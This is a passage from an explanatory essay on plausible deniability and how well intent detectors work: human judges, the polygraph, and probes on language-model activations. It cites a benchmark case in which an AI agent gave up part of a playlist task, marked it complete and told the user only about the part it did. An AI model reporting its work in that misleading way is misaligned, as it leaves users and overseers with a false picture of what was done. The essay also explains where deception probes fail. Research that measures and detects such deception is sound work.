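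The two cases differ, though, because the evidence against Mickaël would be the same if he had paid, whereas an innocent driver would probably not have set off the alarm. Whether this difference gives the officer knowledge may depend on why false alarms happen. Peet mentions the philosopher Martin Smith's idea that our evidence properly supports a belief only if the belief's being false would require an explanation. A false alarm needs no special explanation if the detector goes off for one innocent driver in a hundred because some people are nervous. But if false alarms happen only when a part has failed, each one does need an explanation, and the officer might reasonably claim to know. Two detectors with the same β and α could therefore have different effects on deniability.

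A single fact about the driver can also remove his deniability where a more accurate detector can't. Peet notes that Bassa would lose his deniability if the officer knew he understood the rules for paying traffic fines, because she could then rule out the naive explanation. On this view, a text message in which the driver asked a friend how much to offer would weaken his deniability more than improving the detector's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

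### What the denial changes

The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou proposed a rival account in 2023, which Peet criticises at length. They define deniability by what would happen if the speaker denied the hidden meaning. In one version, she has deniability if her audience would then not know that she meant it. In the other, she has it if her audience could no longer properly treat it as a reason for actions or emotions. In both versions, the audience may know what she meant until she denies it.

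Dinges and Zakkou distinguish deniability from "untouchability", which a speaker has when acting against her would be practically irrational. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, illustrates this with a case modelled on one of theirs. A drunken politician tells a constituent that she supports a bill only because she took money from oil companies. Her staff offer him $1 million to keep quiet, and then the press offers him $5 million to talk. He first has more to gain by staying silent and then by speaking, although his evidence about what she said hasn't changed. Dinges and Zakkou find it odd to say that the politician gains deniability with the first offer and loses it with the second.

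By this distinction, much of the deniability in the probability models looks more like untouchability. Suppose an alarm leaves two officers 89% sure that a driver is offering a bribe. The officer who requires 80% certainty makes the arrest, while the one who requires 90% lets the driver go. They have the same evidence and differ only in their stakes. An alarm can also remove deniability but leave untouchability in place, as when an officer is certain that the police chief's son has offered him a bribe but doesn't arrest him for fear of losing his job.

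Their account also affects when to use a lie detector. If an alarm went off while Bassa denied offering a bribe, his denial would do little to weaken what the officer knew.

Peet objects that a denial can't take knowledge away from an officer who was expecting it. Bassa would deny offering a bribe whether he had offered one or had only wanted to pay his fine. In the terms used earlier, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an officer who was 89% sure after an alarm is still 89% sure after the denial. Peet concludes that the officer never knew in the first place. This seems right for a routine roadside denial, although Peet accepts that a skilful denial can raise a possibility that the hearer hadn't taken seriously.

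Dinges and Zakkou also object to views like Peet's because speakers can plausibly deny much of what they say. If deniability meant that hearers didn't know what speakers meant, hearers would seldom know what they had been told, and could seldom learn from it. Peet replies that plausible deniability may be less common than the objection assumes, and that hearers could still learn something if it were common. A hiker told that the campsite is "some distance" away may not know that it is miles off, but he can know that it isn't right next to him.

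### Denying what everyone knows

Berstler argues that some deniability doesn't depend on what the hearer knows. In her example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael in a faculty meeting and says she knows nobody would ever dream of breaching the confidentiality of the proceedings. Everyone may know she is accusing him, but he still can't respond as he could to an open accusation.

Berstler explains this with social norms against acknowledging things. Under a "two-tracking" norm, people may insult each other in hints as long as their open conversation stays courteous, and nobody may openly acknowledge the insults. If Michael said that Lucy's accusation hurt him, he would be the one breaking the norm. MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* reports that she compares this to the Cold War, in which rivals fought proxy battles to avoid a direct conflict. She advises someone in Michael's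 position to answer with a clever hint of his own.

Open secrets have a similar effect. An open secret is something that most of a group jointly believes, but that nobody may take for granted when dealing with the others, or even mention is a secret. Suppose everyone in town knows that waiters take bribes, and a customer asks whether there is a way to shorten the wait for a table. If a waiter replied that the restaurant doesn't take bribes, he would break the norm, because he would have to acknowledge the secret to understand her question as an offer of a bribe.

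More accuracy makes little difference here. Everyone in the faculty meeting already knows what Lucy meant, so a perfect detector would tell them nothing, and if Michael held up its reading he would break the same norm as if he complained. The earlier rule for acting on an alarm can imitate this with an extra cost, N, for acknowledging a hint openly, whether or not the hearer has understood it correctly. His standard of proof then rises from F/(F + G) to

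(F + N)/(F + G)

If F is nine times G, the standard is 90% without the norm and 95% when N is half of G. Once N exceeds G, even certainty isn't enough. (This is another unpublished extension, and Berstler would describe the norm as making a response impermissible rather than merely expensive.)

She argues that strategic speakers can exploit norms like these if a group has them, but her argument doesn't establish which groups do. Such norms seem much more likely among colleagues than between a driver and an honest officer, whose job requires him to acknowledge a bribe.

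Legal rules can also protect a speaker whose meaning is obvious. Berstler discusses *Bronston v. United States*, a 1973 case in which Bronston, a witness, was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, which was true but implied that he had not, when he had. American perjury law requires a false statement, not just a misleading implication, so a detector that proved what Bronston meant would not have made his answer perjury.

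### What a reasonable hearer would understand

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that nobody can pin an insinuation on a speaker, because it depends on private intentions and we can't refute lies about those. Camp disagrees in *Just saying, just kidding*, arguing that a speaker is liable for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand in that context, whatever he later claims to have intended. He keeps his deniability only while his words have another interpretation that the hearer can't rule out. That interpretation must rest on assumptions that would be reasonable in the conversation, and it must make the remark at least minimally cooperative. If every reasonable interpretation commits him to the same objectionable message, he is liable for it.

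An intent detector matters less under this standard, because the standard doesn't depend on what was in the speaker's mind. But some of the evidence we have counted as a detector is part of the context. Camp points out that speakers signal hidden messages with pauses, intonation and gestures. A reasonable officer would notice a banknote folded behind the licence, so the banknote makes an innocent interpretation of the driver's words harder to defend. The output of hidden software that analyses the driver's voice wouldn't count in the same way, because a reasonable driver wouldn't expect the officer to have it. It might count if everyone knew that officers used such software.

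The absence of an alarm would not clear an innocent speaker. If nearly everyone who asks to "take care of it here" is offering a bribe, a driver who uses the phrase innocently may be held responsible for an offer he didn't intend. Similarly, the recklessness standard for threats can make a speaker liable for a threat he didn't intend.

### Who knows about the reading?

In another explanation of hints that fool nobody, Pinker and colleagues argue that a hint can keep the speaker's intent from becoming common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. In their example, Harry asks Sally whether she would like to come up and see his etchings, and she declines. Both know that she has turned down a sexual advance. But Sally might suppose that Harry thinks she is naive, and Harry might suppose that Sally thinks he is obtuse,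 so they can carry on as friends. If he had asked her to come up and have sex, they couldn't keep up the fiction of friendship.

Suppose an app privately alerts Sally that Harry's remark was almost certainly an advance. She was nearly sure already, and Harry doesn't know about the app, so they can still pretend the remark was innocent. A private alarm therefore preserves the benefit of hinting, and if Sally is interested, it makes her less likely to miss the hint.

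If the app sounds an alarm that they both hear, each knows that the other heard it. That makes it much harder for them to keep pretending the remark was innocent, even if nobody else finds out. A speaker who hints to protect a relationship may then no longer benefit from hinting.

But an alarm can be false, so common knowledge that it went off isn't common knowledge of what Harry meant. Pinker and colleagues also suggest that a denial need only be possible, not plausible, because even a tiny doubt distinguishes a hint from open speech. If Harry and Sally both know that the app is sometimes wrong, they can blame it and stay friends. An experiment could test this by varying whether both people hear the alarm and whether they believe it can be wrong.

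The driver's main danger is a court. If the officer's reading convinces nobody else, the officer can refuse the bribe but is no better able to prove that the driver offered one, even if the driver hears the alarm too. Suppose a share s of alarms leaves evidence that a court would accept, and honest officers make an arrest only in those cases. Hinting then beats silence when sβ < uR. In the district with 10% honest officers, where uR is 0.6, a detector that catches 90% of requesters deters the driver only if at least two-thirds of its alarms leave such evidence.

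A conversation that Camp discusses shows how hard it can be for a hearer to convince others of what a speaker meant. James Comey testified to the Senate in 2017 that President Trump had said he hoped Comey could let "Flynn go", meaning Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Comey said he took this as a direction because of the circumstances, including that he and Trump were alone. Senator James Risch replied that this wasn't what Trump had said. It was much harder for Comey to convey the circumstances that had persuaded him than to repeat Trump's words.

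Leiken and Park (2025), writing about cryptographic deniability, point out that evidence has always been forgeable and that courts assess it using factors outside cryptographic models. A court could therefore give weight to a detector's reading, even one that could have been forged, if other evidence supported it.

### When the hearer's response is the evidence

The hearer's own actions can also reveal a hidden message. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, give the example of Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in ImClone shortly before bad news about the company became public. The timing made investigators suspect a private tip. Stewart said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60, which would have explained the sale without a tip. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, she made up the agreement.

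In their model, a sender wants to inform a receiver while an outside observer watches. All three see a public message x and the sender's message y, but only the sender and receiver know how the two are related. Cheng and colleagues define two requirements:

- **Secrecy:** the probability of each message y is the same in every state of the world, so y alone tells the observer nothing about the state.
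- **Plausible deniability:** for every preference u that the receiver might have, and every pair (x, y) that can occur, there is some possible preference ũ that would make her action optimal given x alone.

The "possible" preferences are those consistent with what the observer knows about the receiver, namely that she prefers higher actions in higher states and takes a known default action if she has learned nothing.

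Suppose a public forecast of whether a share will rise or fall is right 70% of the time, whichever happens. A tipster wears a red tie when the forecast is right and a blue one when it is wrong. The tie is red 70% of the time whether the share will rise or fall, so the code meets the secrecy requirement, but an investor who knows the code can combine the tie with the forecast to work out what will happen. If the forecast is for a rise and the tie is blue, she sells. Nobody who would otherwise hold the share would sell it because of a forecast that it will rise, so the code fails the plausible deniability requirement.

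This definition covers the hearer's response, whereas the driver's deniability concerns his own words. A corrupt officer who takes a bribe also leaves evidence by not writing a ticket. His supervisor has little reason to suspect him if officers often let drivers off with a warning, but if the rules require a ticket for every driver at that speed, the missing ticket can expose him even if nobody has an intent detector.

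The definition also allows an innocent explanation based on any possible preference, however rare. This kind of deniability is therefore closer to Peet's view, in which the officer can't rule out a naive driver, than to a standard of proof of 90% or 99%.

### What the probability models capture

The probability models capture how a speaker is protected when the hearer is too unsure to act, and their stakes, F and G, capture much of what Dinges and Zakkou call untouchability. The models can also approximate Camp's view if we count only the evidence that a reasonable hearer would use. Berstler's norms fit less well because the models can include them only as a penalty.

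The models leave out Peet's distinction between probability and knowledge. The calculation gives the same result for an officer who is 99% sure because of an alarm and one who is 99% sure because she knows that Bassa understands the rules, but only the second may be in a position to blame him. The models also leave out common knowledge, because they include what the hearer believes about the speaker but not what each thinks the other believes. Finally, they don't include an outside observer who could learn from the hearer's response, while the definition by Cheng and colleagues does.

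These omissions matter least when someone offers a bribe to a stranger who can take the evidence to court. They matter more among friends and colleagues, where hints could remain useful even after a private detector has removed all doubt about their meaning.

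## How good are the intent detectors that exist?

The examples so far used invented error rates. Researchers have measured real error rates mostly on lies, because an experimenter can check whether a statement is false more easily than what the speaker meant by it. A driver can hint without lying, so detectors probably make more errors on veiled requests than on lies.

### People

A roadside officer usually has only his eyes and ears to judge intent. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or equipment. The judges recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, for an average of 54% correct. In our terms, β is 0.47 and α is 0.39.

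An alarm from such a judge has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. On the earlier bell curves, the scores of liars and honest speakers are about 0.2 standard deviations apart, instead of 2. This is partly because lying leaves few visible traces. A review of 158 possible behavioural cues found that most had no link with deception and the rest were generally weak. Police officers, like everyone else, do only slightly better than chance.

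Officers may still be good at understanding hints. The words and the situation alone can make an officer nearly certain that a driver is offering a thinly veiled bribe, as Lee and Pinker's participants expected. The driver's face and voice would add very little.

The judges also called about 57% of all statements true, which is why they did better on truths than on lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this bias in mind and considers the effect of using equal numbers of lies and truths, as these experiments nearly always do. If only 5% of statements were lies, the same judges would be right 60% of the time without being any better at spotting a lie.

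According to *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), lies are even harder to identify when they are mixed with true statements. In one study it describes, people reviewed their own statements and marked the deceptive parts. These made up 37% of the deceptive accounts, but also 29% of the supposedly truthful ones. If lies get harder to detect as the speaker surrounds them with more truth, a hint that contains no lie should be particularly hard to detect.

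### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The main scientific assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It drew on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes that some participants lied about. It concluded that the test can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

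The polygraph's error rates depend on the threshold for failing the test. To show the trade-off, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the evidence supported. The index, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

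With a low threshold, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies but fails 1,598 loyal employees, so β is 0.80 and α is 0.16. With a high threshold, it fails 39 loyal employees but catches only 2 spies, so β is 0.20 and α is about 0.004. Even then, only 2 of the 41 people who fail are spies. These rates come from a model of a fairly good test, and nobody knows the true ones. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) restates the earlier conclusion that the error rate is unknown, and notes that polygraph supporters now claim an accuracy of 90% or better.

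The test makes errors because fear and anxiety affect the body whether or not someone is lying. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond like liars if others already believe they are guilty. This is a problem for using such a machine on a driver who has just made a suspicious remark.

A polygraph also needs a question with a clear answer. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has one, but people may honestly disagree about the answer to "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person?" A driver asked what he meant by his remark would at least know the answer, though nobody else could check it.

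### Language models as readers

*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) tested whether language models understand evasive speech, using cross-examinations from three American criminal trials, including O. J. Simpson's. In one, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many states and courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He replies that no state has, which may be true but doesn't answer the question about courts. When the prosecutor asks about courts again, he admits that one court rejected a line of testimony related to his own.

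Three annotators read about 800 turns. They judged whether each answer committed the witness to something that helped or hurt his side, whether it was relevant, clear and believable, and whether it contradicted anything he had said before. Zheng and colleagues turned these judgments into a benefit score and a penalty score for each answer. Six language models and a reasoning version of each then did the same task.

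The annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.65 for benefits and 0.66 for costs, but the models' scores correlated with the annotators' at only 0.23 and 0.13 on average. The models were good at identifying irrelevant or unclear answers, but bad at determining whether an answer helped the witness. One model first correctly rated the expert's admission as harmful to him, then changed the rating several times because he had softened the admission. Larger models did better, while reasoning versions were generally no better and did worse on costs. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

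Of these tests, this one comes closest to covering true words with a hidden purpose, but it doesn't give us a β or an α. Nobody recorded what the witnesses intended, so the test measures whether a model understands what an answer does for the speaker. The models also had to predict which side an annotator thought had come out ahead in each exchange, and the best had an AUROC of 0.68. The annotators agreed only weakly on this question, which limits how well any model could do.

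### Probes for AI speakers

When the speaker is a language model, researchers can apply a probe to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word or part of a word. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train a linear probe, which bases its score on a weighted sum of these numbers:

1. Give the model the same factual statement under two instructions. One begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person".
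2. Record the activations h at one of the model's layers while it processes the statement.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b for which σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one. (The function σ turns any number into a probability.)
4. Score new responses with the same formula, and set the threshold for an alarm using responses known to be honest.

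Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed influential probes of this kind in 2025. In one version, they added a question asking whether the model's last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and read the activations there. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that this separated deceptive responses from honest ones almost perfectly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt one of the 2025 probes for Llama 3.3 70B and confirmed that it worked on a role-playing test.

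The training method looks promising for hints because it changes only the instruction and keeps the words the same, but the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that made no claim, so that the model wasn't lying under either instruction. Probes could still tell the instructions apart, although they didn't consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers. Such a probe might detect a model that has been told to hide a request but miss one that hides it without being told to. Other probes have the opposite limitation. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that developers often train so-called deception probes on data that effectively make them lie detectors.

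### New kinds of lies

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of lie could detect others. They trained the probes on outright fabrications, then tested them on four kinds of lies in outputs from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for a logistic-regression probe about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

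| Lie | AUROC | Lies caught | AUROC if trained on the same lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues report catching 99% of lies, but not how many honest answers they also flagged. We can work out a minimum from the AUROC. A probe with detection rate β and false-positive rate α has an AUROC of at least β(1 − α), because the detection rate never falls as the threshold is lowered. So α is at least 1 − AUROC/β, which is 15% for the first kind of lie and 59% for the third.

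An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to give honest answers higher scores than lies. A hearer could in principle reverse the probe's verdicts, but he would first have to know which kind of lie he was dealing with. The last column shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes lies from honest answers, but in a form that the original probe can't use.

Broader training may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user expected a false answer. A probe trained on all of these did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. A probe for veiled requests would therefore probably need to train on veiled requests that are reliably labelled with the speaker's intent. More facts of the usual sort are unlikely to replace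 such examples, because in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, differences in the subject and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in probes' performance.

### Statements that mislead without being false

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for misleading but true reports as well as false ones. AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps while under pressure from, for example, a superior's order or a corrupted file. Another AI model then compares what the agent told the user with a log of what it did, checking for false claims, evasive wording, and omissions of important facts the agent knew.

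In one task, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. It added the songs but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and told the user about the additions. This report was true, but it would leave the user thinking everything was done.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of three kinds of deception and tested them on runs by Google's Gemini models. The probe for false claims caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs when false alarms were allowed on 1% of innocent turns, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A combined detector, which gave an alarm if any of the three probes did, caught 7, 14 and 29 of 39 deceptive runs at the same false-alarm rates. It probably did worse because the three probes had to share the same allowance of false alarms. Only two of the 39 runs involved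 something other than a false claim, so we can learn almost nothing from this test about how well probes detect misleading truths.

These hit rates are for whole runs, while the false-alarm rates are for single turns. Runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 28% of honest runs. The probe's AUROC of 0.979, which appears to be for whole runs, is too high for that many honest runs to be flagged. By similar reasoning to before, the false-positive rate per run, α, is at most (1 − AUROC)/(1 − β), or about 5% at this threshold. The 57% hit rate therefore probably corresponds to a false-positive rate between 2% and 5% per run.

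Zhang and colleagues fed the transcript to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than those of the agent that had written the report. The result is therefore closer to a test of whether a model reading the transcript can detect intent than of whether the agent's own activations reveal it.

### What an officer could do with these rates

The table below applies the measured and modelled rates to hints, assuming that detectors work as well on hints as on lies. A lenient officer acts once he is 50% sure the remark is a request, and a strict one once he is 90% sure. The last two columns show whether hinting still pays if all honest officers are lenient and use the detector only on drivers who make the remark. As before, the driver stops hinting if officers act on alarms and β is above 0.6 where 10% of officers are honest, or above about 0.16 where 30% are.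 The probe rows are for a hypothetical AI agent with the driver's payoffs, because probes can't be used on people.

| Detector | Base rate | Chance of a request after an alarm | Who would act | Hint pays, 10% honest | Hint pays, 30% honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (β = 0.47, α = 0.39) | 1% | 1.2% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| People | 10% | 12% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| People | 30% | 34% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
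| Polygraph, low threshold (0.80, 0.16) | 1% | 4.8% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Polygraph, low threshold | 10% | 36% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Polygraph, low threshold | 30% | 68% | Lenient | No | No |
| Polygraph, high threshold (0.20, 0.004) | 1% | 34% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 10% | 85% | Lenient | Yes | No |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 30% | 96% | Both | Yes | No |
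| Probe for false claims (0.57, 0.02) | 1% | 22% | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Probe for false claims | 10% | 76% | Lenient | Yes | No |
| Probe for false claims | 30% | 92% | Both | Yes | No |

When only 1% of speakers are requesters, no detector in the table gives even the lenient officer enough reason to act. Where 10% of officers are honest, hinting stops being worthwhile in only one row, and it would be worthwhile in every row if officers were strict. The low-threshold polygraph catches enough requesters to deter the driver but gives too many false alarms for a strict officer to act on. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms enough for a strict officer to act, but the polygraph then catches too few requesters to deter the driver.

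The probe comes close to doing both, since its β of 0.57 is just below the driver's threshold of 0.6. The test included only 37 deceptive runs, so we can't be confident which side of the threshold the true β is on. If the probe's false-positive rate is 5% rather than 2%, an alarm at a base rate of 30% means an 83% chance of a request, which is no longer enough for a strict officer.

### Outside the laboratory

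The base rate of deception can vary widely even among models given the same tasks. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 25% of the runs that the judge could decide, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. If the probe's 57% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate held for all three models, an alarm would be right about 90% of the time for Gemini and a third of the time for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were designed to tempt the models to deceive, so deception rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

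The speaker also has more at stake outside the laboratory. Polygraph examiners argue that real suspects are easier to read than volunteers because they care more about the result. The National Research Council found neither a convincing reason nor clear evidence for this claim, and judged that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy. Higher stakes also make innocent people more nervous. If this doubled the false-positive rate of the low-threshold polygraph, the chance that a speaker who set off the alarm was making a request would fall from 68% to 52% at a base rate of 30%.

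Studies of real cases avoid artificial stakes but have other problems. The examiner often knows the other evidence against the suspect, so his verdict may reflect that evidence as much as the test. Researchers also often lack independent proof of who was lying. For these reasons, the National Research Council thinks field studies are likely to overestimate accuracy too.

Finally, the speaker may know about the detector. The National Research Council warns that accuracy may be lower for people with a strong incentive to avoid detection, including the requesters an officer most wants to catch. But a detector can also deter people simply because they believe it works. According to the same report, there is no evidence that people confess more readily to an examiner using a real polygraph than to one using a fake they believe is real.

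In the bribery model, the driver decides whether to hint based on what he thinks β is, while an officer who wants to avoid false arrests needs to know the actual rates. A poor detector with a good reputation could therefore stop drivers from hinting, provided they also expect officers to act on its alarms. The National Research Council expects the polygraph's undeserved reputation to fade as evidence against the test accumulates. It worries more that officials who share the public's faith in the test will relax other precautions once someone has passed.
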